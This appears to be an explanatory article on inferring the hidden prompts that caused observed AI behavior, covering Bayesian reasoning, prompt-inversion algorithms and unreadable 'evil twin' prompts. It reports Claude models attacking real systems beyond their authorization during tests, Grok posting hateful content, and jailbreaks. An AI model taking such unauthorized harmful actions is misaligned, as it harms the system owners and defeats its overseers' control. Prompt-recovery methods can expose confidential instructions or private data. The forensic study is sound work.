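# Likelihood-free inference of the prompts that caused observed AI behavior

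## The problem of working back from behavior to prompt

Likelihood-free inference, or simulation-based inference, is a family of statistical methods that estimate what caused an observation when nobody can write a formula for how probable that observation was. The investigator runs the system many times under different possible causes and compares the results with what happened. Here the system is an AI model that has done something notable, such as posting hateful messages or breaking into a company's server, and the unknown cause is the text it received beforehand. That text may be lost or secret, and in at least one lawsuit the two sides disagree about it.

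### How a prompt becomes a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and some newer models have more than 150,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token, and a simple formula turns these logits into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The target model is the model whose behavior needs explaining, and the prompt is everything it received before it acted: system instructions from the company that runs it, user messages and any documents that software retrieved.

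The software usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) and the reply becomes repeatable, but deployed chatbots seldom use this setting.

Different prompts can also lead to the same reply, which is the bigger problem for an investigator. A model will produce "over the lazy dog" with high probability after "The quick brown fox jumps", but also after a plain instruction to repeat the phrase (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*). *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how common this is. It reports a search for prompts of up to three random tokens that would reproduce the output of a very small model.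 When the search had only one output token to match, 98.2% of the prompts it returned as solutions were not the original. That figure fell to 15% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. But a real system prompt may run to thousands of tokens, and there is no reason to expect 50 tokens of output to identify a prompt of that length.

### Bayes' rule for prompts

So the answer to "what was the prompt?" is usually a list of candidates with a probability for each. Bayes' rule gives those probabilities. Write x for a prompt and y for the observed behavior:

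p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The prior, p(x), is the probability of each prompt before the behavior is observed. The likelihood, p(y|x), is the probability that the target model shows the behavior when it receives that prompt. Their product is proportional to the posterior, p(x|y), which is the probability of the prompt given the behavior. Summing this product over every possible prompt gives p(y), the overall rate at which the model shows the behavior. Dividing the product by p(y) makes the posterior probabilities sum to one.

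Summing over every possible prompt is impractical, because GPT-2's vocabulary alone allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. Statisticians have long faced this problem. Gorinova (2022), in *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, points out that even with N unknown yes-or-no quantities, the sum has 2ᴺ terms. Practical methods therefore use samples or a short list of candidate prompts.

How hard the likelihood is to compute depends on y. If y is one exact text, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn, and anyone who can read those probabilities can compute it. If y is "the reply contained a threat", no single product gives the likelihood, because countless different replies contain threats. The investigator has to run the model on the prompt many times and count the replies that contain one. The method is called "likelihood-free" because it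 replaces the calculation with runs of the model.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) show in *BayesPrompt* that searching for the prompt that makes an answer most probable tends to find pseudoprompts, unreadable strings of tokens that produce the answer at least as reliably as a natural question. They attribute this to leaving out the prior, p(x). Nobody would have typed such a string, but a search based on likelihood alone can't take that into account.

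### An example with three kinds of prompt

Suppose a chatbot has sent someone a violent threat, and investigators sort the prompts it receives into three types. Ordinary requests make up 90% of traffic, role-play scenes with a villain 9%, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's safety training) 1%. The investigators run the model many times on each type and count the threats. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same in any real case.

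| Prompt type | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| Villain role-play | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 0.39 |
| Jailbreak | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 | 0.53 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0114 | 1.00 |

Out of 10,000 conversations, about 114 would contain a threat: 9 from ordinary requests, 45 from role-play and 60 from jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are therefore the most probable cause of a threat, even though they are the rarest type of prompt.

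A jailbreak is only slightly more likely than role-play to have caused the threat. Jailbreaks are 9 times rarer than role-play but 12 times more likely to produce a threat, which gives odds of 4 to 3. A jailbreak is a much more likely cause than an ordinary request, since jailbreaks are 90 times rarer but 600 times more likely to produce a threat. Overall, an investigator who blamed a jailbreak would be wrong in 47 cases out of 100. If jailbreaks made up 0.7% of traffic instead of 1%, role-play would be the more likely cause, and an outsider has little hope of knowing that share to within a third of a percentage point.

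### Three different questions

"Which prompt caused this?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that settles one of them may be almost worthless for another.

The historical question, which prompt *did* cause the behavior, has one true answer, and the relevant prior depends on what prompts this particular system received. *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI includes a similar dispute over what it took to make ChatGPT reproduce the newspaper's articles. Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024) reports that OpenAI told the court the Times had needed tens of thousands of tries and deceptive prompts, and that normal people do not use its products this way. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports the Times' reply that the opening words or sentences of its articles were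 enough. In Bayesian terms, OpenAI argued that the prompts had a tiny prior and a low likelihood of producing the articles, while the Times argued that a simple prompt had a high likelihood of doing so.

The likelihoods in the table are for a single run, but the number of runs can change the posterior a lot. If somebody sends the same prompt 1,000 times and publishes only the worst reply, an ordinary request has a 63% chance of yielding at least one threat (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the other two types are almost certain to yield one. With those figures in the table, ordinary requests go from 8% of the posterior to 85%. A screenshot on social media doesn't show how many attempts failed. It may also be fake. Skapars and colleagues discuss "slander attacks", in which someone falsely claims that a company's model produced a harmful text, so the list of candidates needs an entry for "no prompt at all".

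A different question is which prompts *would* cause the behavior. Any prompt that works is an answer, whether or not anyone ever sent it. Li and colleagues train models to produce such prompts so that developers can find failures before users do. A fluent prompt that elicits a threat 99% of the time answers this question very well, but it is only weak evidence of what caused an observed threat until someone shows that the system was likely to receive that prompt.

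The last question is which part of a known prompt mattered. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced hateful posts on X after an update brought back a set of deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The team had the instructions on file, so it did not need to infer the prompt. Instead it ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and running the model again. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the team singled out three passages, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The quoted statement does not give the rate of hateful posts with and without each passage, so readers cannot tell how much each one contributed.

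Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with transcripts of incidents where its Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Staff edited the evidence in the transcripts and re-ran the models from chosen points. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorized it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Which parts of a prompt matter therefore depends on the model.

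### What the investigator can see, and do

A single exact text is the least informative observation. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess prompts from a single reply by the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and it recovered none of them exactly. They trained a second model on the probabilities Llama 2 gave to every possible next token. It recovered 23% of prompts exactly for the chat version and 27% for the version without chat training.

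The gap is so large because the probabilities retain information about the whole prompt. When Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, the next-token probabilities much further on changed slightly, mostly for tokens so improbable that they would almost never appear in a reply. Skapars and colleagues recovered 0.7% of their three-token prompts exactly from the text of one output token, and 16.7% from the text of a hundred. With all the logits for just one token, they recovered 99.9%.

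Having many replies to the same hidden prompt is a middle case. If the chatbot in the example runs on one fixed prompt and a second independent run also produces a threat, each likelihood is squared, and the posterior probability of the jailbreak rises from 0.53 to 0.94. Further replies can be collected only while the prompt is still in place and someone can query the chatbot.

Often the observation is a kind of behavior rather than a particular text, and the judge that recognizes it is usually another language model. Li and colleagues define behaviors by a question and an answer, for instance "Why do veins appear blue?" with the mistaken answer that the blood lacks oxygen, and a verifier model scores whether a reply fits. The judge's mistakes then enter the likelihood, and they distort it most where the true rate is low. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a hundred, ordinary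 requests in the example would seem to produce threats at eleven times the real rate. An investigator who took those counts at face value would conclude that ordinary requests were the most probable cause, with a probability of 46%.

An AI agent's behavior can also be a long sequence of actions. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and everything the agent's tools returned became part of the prompt for its next step. Any exact sequence of that length has an extremely small probability under every prompt, including the true one. The investigator therefore has to use a coarser description, such as "took a severely harmful action", and count how often it occurs. In a simulated replica of one scenario, Mythos 5 took such an action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. These rates are likelihoods in the sense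 of Bayes' rule, but they are for a replica, and Anthropic is cautious about how far they apply to the real world.

Access to the target model also limits what an investigator can compute. A developer, or anyone studying a model with downloadable weights, can read the logits and internal activations. Outsiders work through a company's interface, which may show the probabilities of a few top tokens or only text. Morris and colleagues show that users can recover probabilities even from a text-only interface if it lets them add a bonus to a chosen token's score. They search for the smallest bonus that makes the token the model's top choice, then calculate the token's probability from that bonus. Recovering the full distribution takes one search per token in the vocabulary, or about half a million queries for 32,000 tokens at 16-bit precision. If the interface shows only text and lacks this control,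 an investigator has to estimate probabilities by running the model many times and counting how often each output appears.

### Four ways to attempt it

Exact recovery computes the prompt rather than estimating it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that different inputs produce different internal activations and built an algorithm that recovers the text from them, which assumes that the investigator has those activations. Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample with the model's own probabilities, editing a candidate prompt step by step according to Bayes' rule. This assumes that the likelihood is computable and that a language model's probability for a prompt is a reasonable approximation of how often people send it. Approximate Bayesian computation draws prompts from a prior, runs the target model on each and keeps those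 whose output is close to what was observed. It requires no access beyond running the model, but it does require a believable prior and a sensible measure of "close". Trained inverse models, such as *PTP* (2026), which generates the prompt backwards from the reply, do the heavy computation once, during training, and assume that the training prompts resemble the one being inferred.

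## The view that the original prompt can be recovered exactly

The most ambitious of these approaches does not use probabilities. It reads the prompt directly from the model's internal state, on the premise that the state holds the whole prompt. This premise contradicts a common assumption that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, lose information about their input. A transformer normalizes and averages numbers at every layer, so one might expect many different prompts to produce the same state.

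### Why two prompts don't leave the same state

While a model reads a prompt, it computes a hidden state for each token: a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small) that depends on that token and on everything before it. The state at the last position determines the probabilities of the next token. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no two prompts share a last state. Write r(x; θ) for the last state that a model with parameters θ computes from the prompt x. For any two prompts x and x′ that fit in the model's context window,

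x ≠ x′ ⟹ r(x; θ) ≠ r(x′; θ)

Mathematicians call such a mapping injective. The theorem holds with probability one for a standard left-to-right transformer whose components are real-analytic, meaning they are smooth in a strict sense that excludes jumps and corners. The model's developers must also have drawn its initial parameters at random from a continuous distribution and trained it for a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

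The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's parameters. Because every component of the model is real-analytic, so is this distance, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. (A line on a sheet of paper is such a set, because a random point has no chance of landing on it.) The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two prompts, for instance those that make part of the network copy the first token on which they differ into the last state. A randomly initialized model therefore separates them with probability one. This remains true after training, because a gradient descent step can't flatten a region of parameter space that has volume into a set that has none.

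Someone could still deliberately create a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input). The theorem also treats states as exact real numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per number, the last state of GPT-2 Small holds 12,288 bits. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 787 tokens takes slightly more, so some pairs of prompts that long must share a rounded state.

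But nearly all prompts of that kind are gibberish, and collisions don't seem to matter in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

### Reading the prompt back, one token at a time

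Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt. It works because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. Anyone who has the states at every position can therefore solve for the tokens in order.

If the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b", SipIt first runs the model on a, b and c and compares each result with the first observed state. Only a matches. It then runs the model on "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares each result with the second observed state. Only "a b" matches. With a real vocabulary, SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In the worst case it checks the whole vocabulary at every position, which for a 20-token GPT-2 prompt means about a million checks, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

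SipIt still finds the right token when the observed states are inexact, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position.

In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, some of them random strings, SipIt recovered every token. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, whereas trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on each of two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though the researchers had rounded the models' weights to 4 bits.

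Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) independently reproduced the result in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. They ran the released SipIt code on 100 ten-token prompts from web pages and recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own variant is much slower and recovered 97.5% of prompts at its best setting, but it also feeds each recovered token back through the model and compares the resulting state with the observed one. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was roughly ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for right ones, so an investigator can tell whether a recovery worked without seeing the original prompt.

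This evidence is among the strongest in this field, but to use SipIt an investigator needs the hidden state at every position. The theorem implies that the last state alone would be enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for doing this to future work. Whoever stored the states could also have stored the prompt, which takes up much less space. At 32 bits per number, one hidden state of GPT-2 Small takes up 3,072 bytes, while the token itself needs two. SipIt is therefore useful in an investigation only when the states survive and the text does not. Słowikowski and Majewski mention systems in which a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends only the resulting numbers to a server, and others that cache the hidden states of sensitive documents.

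### Searching from the logits

Suppose the investigator has the model's weights and the logits behind a reply, but no hidden states. The logits depend on all the prompt's tokens at once, so the investigator can no longer recover the tokens one position at a time. Skapars and colleagues built a search algorithm called SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam) for this situation.

Inside the model, each prompt token is a one-hot vector: a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and a 0 everywhere else. Jumping between such vectors gives a search very little sense of direction. SODA instead lets every position hold a blend, say 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", which it can shift gradually. It begins with an equal blend of the entire vocabulary at each position and then repeats four steps:

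1. Run the model on the blend and measure how far the resulting logits are from the observed ones.
2. Work out how that gap would change if each token's score went up a little, and adjust the scores with Adam, a standard optimizer that sets its steps from running averages of past gradients.
3. Shrink all the scores toward zero (by 10% for the smallest model), which makes it harder for an early favorite to take over.
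4. Take the heaviest token at each position, run the model on that real prompt and stop if the logits match.

SODA leaves out a correction that Adam normally applies to its running averages. It clears those averages every 50 steps so that the search can change direction suddenly, and it restarts from a random blend every 1,500 steps.

The method depends on these seemingly minor adjustments. On TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random prompts one to ten tokens long. That fell to 20.0% without the shrinking step, 44.2% without the resets, and 45.5% with Adam's usual correction. The best earlier method recovered 19.7%.

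The next table gives the percentage of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly from all the logits for a single output token, with 1,000 prompts at each length.

| Model | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 6 tokens | 7 tokens | 9 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.9 | 86.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-2 (85M) | 99.9 | 99.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 29.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 100.0 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 71.4 | 32.9 | 2.3 |
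| Qwen-2.5 (0.5B) | 99.9 | 93.2 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 (3B) | 100.0 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

The number of parameters matters less than one might think. The large GPT-2 is about as easy to invert as the small one, while the 0.5B Qwen model, whose vocabulary is three times as large as theirs, is much harder. Prompt length matters a great deal. For the 3B Qwen model, the recovery rate falls from 100% at one token to 14% at six and 0% at nine, and a search that runs to its limit takes about 25 minutes per prompt.

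Ordinary language is easier to recover than random tokens. With TinyStories-33M and prompts of up to ten tokens, SODA recovered 95.7% of snippets from children's stories and 87.6% of snippets from Reddit comments. With 100 restarts, it found a few prompts as long as 17 tokens. A more realistic test used messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained made-up personal data. SODA recovered none of these messages exactly and placed only 139 of roughly 20,000 private tokens correctly.

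The search works for a short question to a small model. No result so far covers a system prompt near a thousand tokens long or a model near the size that companies deploy.

### When only the text is left

An outsider may have only the text of the reply, or the text and a few of the top logits. Skapars and colleagues also tested these cases, using TinyStories-33M, random prompts of up to three tokens and 1,000 search steps. The figures are again percentages of prompts recovered exactly.

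| What the search could see | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Text and the top logit | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Text and the top 5 logits | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

A few top logits per token help a lot in recovering the prompt if the reply is long enough, which is useful when an interface shows them. From text alone, the search fails on five out of six prompts even with 100 output tokens, although these prompts are at most three tokens long.

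When SODA failed to recover a prompt from text, the cause was probably the difficulty of the search rather than a lack of information in the text. Wrong matches had disappeared by 50 output tokens, so in these cases SODA had found no prompt that produced the observed reply. Logits provide a measure of how close a candidate prompt is and a direction to move in, whereas text only provides a measure of how far each observed token is from being the model's first choice. Once a token is the first choice, it gives the search no further guidance. The search also has difficulty in the bottom row of the table, where recovery from all the logits gets slightly worse as the output grows, even though more output can only add information.

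The text-only results also assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. If the model picked tokens at random, as deployed chatbots do, some observed tokens wouldn't be the most likely ones even with the true prompt, so the search would have no clear signal to stop. The investigator also has to guess the prompt's length and repeat the search for each guess. Trained inverse models avoid some of these problems but introduce others.

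### How many replies it takes

The number of possible replies limits how much one reply can reveal about the prompt. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits, so ten carry about 156. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit. Identifying an arbitrary ten-token prompt therefore takes at least 157 such replies, and the real number would be higher because the replies are partly random. A hundred words of free text can carry far more information than a yes-or-no reply.

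Bayes' rule gives a more precise account for any two candidates. Let x* be the true prompt and x a rival, and suppose the same hidden prompt has produced n independent replies, y₁ to yₙ. The log of the posterior odds is

log [p(x*|y₁…yₙ) / p(x|y₁…yₙ)] = log [p(x*) / p(x)] + Σ log [p(yᵢ|x*) / p(yᵢ|x)]

Each reply adds one term to the sum. When x* is the prompt, the average of that term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of replies that the two prompts produce. The expected log odds after n replies are therefore the prior log odds plus n × KL. With natural logarithms, log odds are measured in nats, and odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats.

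Suppose a chatbot answers "yes" 60% of the time under one system prompt and 50% under another. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats. If the first prompt is the real one, an investigator who starts from even odds should expect to need about 230 replies to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favor. If the rates were 90% and 10%, the investigator should expect to need only three.

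The KL divergence is zero only if two prompts produce exactly the same distribution of replies. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extended the injectivity proof from hidden states to next-token probabilities, so for a model that meets the conditions, different prompts always give at least slightly different distributions. In theory, enough replies will therefore distinguish the true prompt from any other.

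Additional replies help recover the prompt only if they contain new information. Under greedy decoding, repeating a question produces the same reply, so an investigator has to ask different questions.

### Different prompts, nearly the same replies

The number of replies needed to identify the prompt could be two or two million, depending on how similar the replies to its closest rivals are. Several groups have looked for rivals that produce very similar replies. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary instructions, generated 100 replies to each with the chat model Vicuna-7B and searched for the prompt that made those replies most probable. The results are mostly unreadable pseudoprompts, as expected from a search without a prior. For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of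 stars efect".

For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the same replies and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. Its suggestions were fluent and sensible, such as "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Yet for about 92% of the instructions, the unreadable twins had a lower KL divergence from the original than GPT-4's suggestions did. In the five examples the paper prints in full, the twins are 1.6 to 4.4 nats from the original, while GPT-4's suggestions are 13 to 19 nats from it.

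By the arithmetic above, two or three full replies are enough to tell an original from its twin at odds of 100 to 1. The twins are therefore close to the originals but not equivalent to them, and in almost every case the original still fit the replies better than anything the search found. The gap is larger for GPT-4's suggestions. At 14 nats, an average reply is about a million times more probable under the original wording than under a reasonable paraphrase. Anyone who can compute these probabilities can apparently learn a lot from a reply about the exact wording of the prompt.

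Some natural prompts are much closer to each other than that. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) removed one token at a time and measured how much the replies changed. In "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed." the final period had the largest effect, at 17.8 nats, followed by "Bob" at 1.07 and "picture" at 0.94. Every other word had a smaller effect, so it would take at least five replies to establish that "proudly" was in the prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) found that unreadable prompts also contain filler tokens that don't affect the output. In a long prompt with many words that have little or no effect, the number of variants that would pass for the original grows very quickly.

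The 2025 paper also shows that an investigator's ability to tell prompts apart depends heavily on what they can observe. A simple classifier using a few of the model's activations could distinguish unreadable prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even though the two kinds of prompt produced similar outputs.

These near-equivalents also work across models. Melamed and colleagues optimized their twins on Vicuna, but the twins got the top rating for answering the original instruction in more than half of cases on nearly every other model they tried, including 75 out of 100 on Google's Gemini Pro. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) scrambled short passages into strings that models could translate back, then asked ordinary questions about them. Across the models they tested, accuracy was 82.0% of its normal level for simple facts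 about invented entities and 61.6% for easy math problems.

### Ten thousand replies to one hidden prompt

The best test of how much one can learn about a prompt from many replies comes from subliminal learning. If a model told to love cats writes thousands of lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists may start to prefer cats too, although a human reader sees only numbers. Hu and colleagues asked whether one could work out the hidden instruction from the lists.

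In theory, the original prompt can be recovered exactly. The average surprise of the replies under a candidate prompt (the negative log of their probability) equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the reply distributions of the true prompt and the candidate. The divergence is zero for the true prompt and, by the injectivity result, positive for all others, so only the true prompt has the lowest average surprise. This assumes an unlimited supply of unfiltered replies sampled from the model's full distribution. Hu and colleagues' own data don't meet these assumptions, because the team used Qwen's default settings, which cut off improbable tokens, and discarded badly formatted replies.

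The experiment used system prompts about four animals: cats, dogs, eagles and owls. For each animal, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continued lists of numbers under a prompt that began, for instance, "You love cats", and 10,000 replies were kept. Each recovery method was then run five times per animal, with different random seeds.

The paper's own method, SALVE, begins with a soft prompt of 128 vectors that can take any values, not just those of real tokens. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to make the number lists as probable as possible. SALVE then puts the soft prompt where the system prompt normally goes and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The answers are often vague, so SALVE builds the final text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 continuations for each of the four best drafts, tests them on 256 of the number lists and keeps the four that fit best.

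Of the 20 prompts that SALVE recovered, 18 named the right animal. When Hu and colleagues gave them to the model as system prompts, it named that animal as its favorite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the originals. Two closely related methods, which also ask the model to put a soft prompt into words, succeeded 17 and 18 times.

None of the seven other optimizers named the animal in 20 attempts each. Some returned gibberish that fit the data almost as well as the readable prompts did. Another used GPT-5.4-mini to read examples and suggest better prompts, but it produced generic instructions about continuing number lists, which fit worse than an empty prompt. It did much better when the trace was visible, recovering a hidden instruction to use only the digits 6 and 7 in all five attempts.

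None of SALVE's successes was an exact recovery. For the cat data, its best prompt describes an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats" and adds several sentences that the original doesn't contain. The average surprise was 0.410 for the true prompts and 0.437 for SALVE's. These must be averages per token, in nats, because a total of 0.410 for a whole reply would mean that the model gave an entire list of made-up numbers a probability of 66%.

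The gap of 0.027 is nearly negligible for a single reply. A reply of about 40 tokens favors the true prompt by roughly 1.1 nats, or odds of 3 to 1, which a modest difference in prior probability would cancel out. Over 10,000 replies, the same gap adds up to about 11,000 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for the true wording over SALVE's version. The data could therefore identify the exact words if the search came across them. The obstacle is the search, as in the text-only tests of SODA, where the information was probably there but the algorithm couldn't find it.

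The details in a recovered prompt can also be wrong. In a related experiment with preference data that Hu and colleagues had selected for sycophancy, SALVE produced a prompt that promised only compliments and then mentioned being "very judgmental about carbs". The actual selection prompt didn't mention food. One of the related methods, applied to the owl data, produced fluent text about the elegance of cats.

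These methods return a prompt even when there never was one. Hu and colleagues also gave models an animal preference by adding a vector to their activations, without any written instruction. In 22 of 108 runs, SALVE returned a prompt that named the animal, although nobody had written one like it.

### One prompt or a family of prompts

Whether two prompts are equivalent therefore depends on the evidence as well as on the prompts. For an investigator with n replies, they are practically the same if n × KL is too small to outweigh their prior odds. The investigator can't distinguish "You love cats" from a wordier version after seeing one list of numbers, but can easily do so after seeing a thousand.

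It makes sense to look for the exact prompt when the hidden states survive, whatever the prompt's length, or when the full logits survive and the prompt is short. In most other cases, the realistic target is a family of prompts with much the same effect. An investigator who wants to know why a chatbot keeps praising cats may only need to learn that its instructions told it to, not how they were worded. But a family of prompts isn't enough when the dispute is about the wording, such as whether a user typed a particular person's name.

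Exact identification from text looks much more promising than the search results suggest when somebody already has a list of candidates that includes the true prompt. With access to the model's probabilities, checking a candidate takes a single pass. If the other candidates are as far from the original as GPT-4's paraphrases were, about 14 nats, a typical reply would favor the true prompt by about 1,200 to 1, even against a thousand equally plausible alternatives combined. Two parties who disagree about which of two prompts produced a long reply could in principle settle it this way, as long as they had the same version of the model and knew the sampling settings. Prompts that differ by a single word in a long set of instructions would be much harder to tell apart.

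## The view that the model's own probabilities should be used

One objection to likelihood-free inference as a whole is that it is unnecessary for open language models. Statisticians developed these methods for simulators, such as epidemic models, whose output probabilities nobody can calculate. A language model does calculate its output probabilities, so anyone who has the weights can check a candidate prompt against a recorded reply in a single pass and use ordinary Bayesian methods.

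Simulation would also be infeasible for reproducing an exact text. Suppose the true prompt gives each token of a 40-token reply a probability of about 40%. The whole reply then has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁶, so an investigator would need about 10¹⁶ runs to see the model repeat it once.

The sum over all possible prompts, p(y), still can't be computed, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) doesn't need it. MCMC is a random walk between candidate prompts. If it runs for long enough, it visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step depends on the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which p(y) cancels. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses the same cancellation to sample replies from a reweighted version of a language model's distribution.

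### Why the best-fitting prompt is often gibberish

Searching for the prompt with the highest likelihood is simpler, but it tends to produce pseudoprompts. Suppose the reply is "Roger Federer". The question "who has the most wimbledon singles titles" might produce this reply with a probability of 0.30, while some garbled string might produce it with a probability of 0.90. The garbled string's log-likelihood is 1.1 nats higher (−0.1 against −1.2), so the search would favor it.

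Now add log p(x), the log-probability of the prompt itself as a piece of text. If this is −35 for the question and −110 for the garbled string, the totals are −36.2 and −110.1, and the question wins by 74 nats. (These numbers are invented, but a gap of this kind is typical of readable and unreadable text.)

Garbled strings that produce a given answer are easy to find because there are so many garbled strings. If ordinary English carries about 3 nats per token, there are around 10¹³ typical ten-token prompts, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings. There are then some 10³⁴ unreadable strings for every readable one, and for almost any short answer, a few of them will produce it by accident.

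The missing prior is only part of the explanation. The unreadable twins that Melamed and colleagues found nearly always fit the replies worse than the original instructions, so they must have come partly from a search that got stuck. Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts more readable, but they fit the replies better than the unpenalized ones in only 30% of cases. The prior matters most when there is little evidence, as with a two-word answer.

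Nando Tezoh and colleagues found something similar when they added the prior to GCG, a standard search that uses gradients to suggest token swaps and keeps the best one. The search still returned strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" when it started from random tokens, but it did about as well as their own method when it started from a readable question. So a search needs a sensible starting point as well as the right formula.

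### Language models that run backwards

One source of starting points is a reverse language model, which predicts each token from the tokens that come after it. Researchers can train one by reversing the order of the tokens in every document and training as usual. Given a reply, the model writes text that could have come before it.

Pfau et al. (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, used a small reverse language model, with 160 million parameters, to guide a search for openings that made Pythia-160m, a forward model of the same size, likely to continue with a toxic statement. The openings it found raised that probability more than those found by GCG, and they were also more likely to work on Llama 2.

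In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained much larger reverse models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens. Perfect forward and reverse models would assign the same probability to any text, because the chain rule of probability works in either direction. However, the reverse models learned more slowly than forward models trained on the same data and ended up making worse predictions.

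Their output is plausible but not necessarily correct. Given the worked answer "She eats 3 eggs every day" followed by 3 × 7 = 21, the model wrote a question about Alyssa's cat, who loves eggs. The question fits the arithmetic, but the answer doesn't mention Alyssa or a cat.

Li and colleagues point out that a general reverse model inverts natural language as a whole rather than a particular target model. Given a threat, it might write the preceding paragraph of a crime novel, because that is where threats often appear in its training data. A particular chatbot might not respond to that paragraph with the threat, and an investigator can check this using the chatbot's own probabilities.

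### BayesPrompt, one edit at a time

BayesPrompt combines the two. A reverse model drafts a question and the target model's probabilities guide the revisions. For the draft, Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, on reversed question-answer pairs. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a starting question from the reverse model, given the answer.
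2. Propose an edit at a random position. In 60% of cases the edit replaces one or two tokens, in 20% it inserts a token and in 20% it deletes one. A language model suggests any new token, either from the words to its left or from the words to its right together with the answer.
3. Calculate the probability of accepting the edit.
4. Accept or reject the edit at random with that probability, then go back to step 2.

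The third step uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which dates from the 1950s. Write π(x) for p(y|x) p(x), and Q(x′|x) for the probability of proposing x′ when the current prompt is x. The acceptance probability is

α = min(1, [π(x′) Q(x|x′)] / [π(x) Q(x′|x)])

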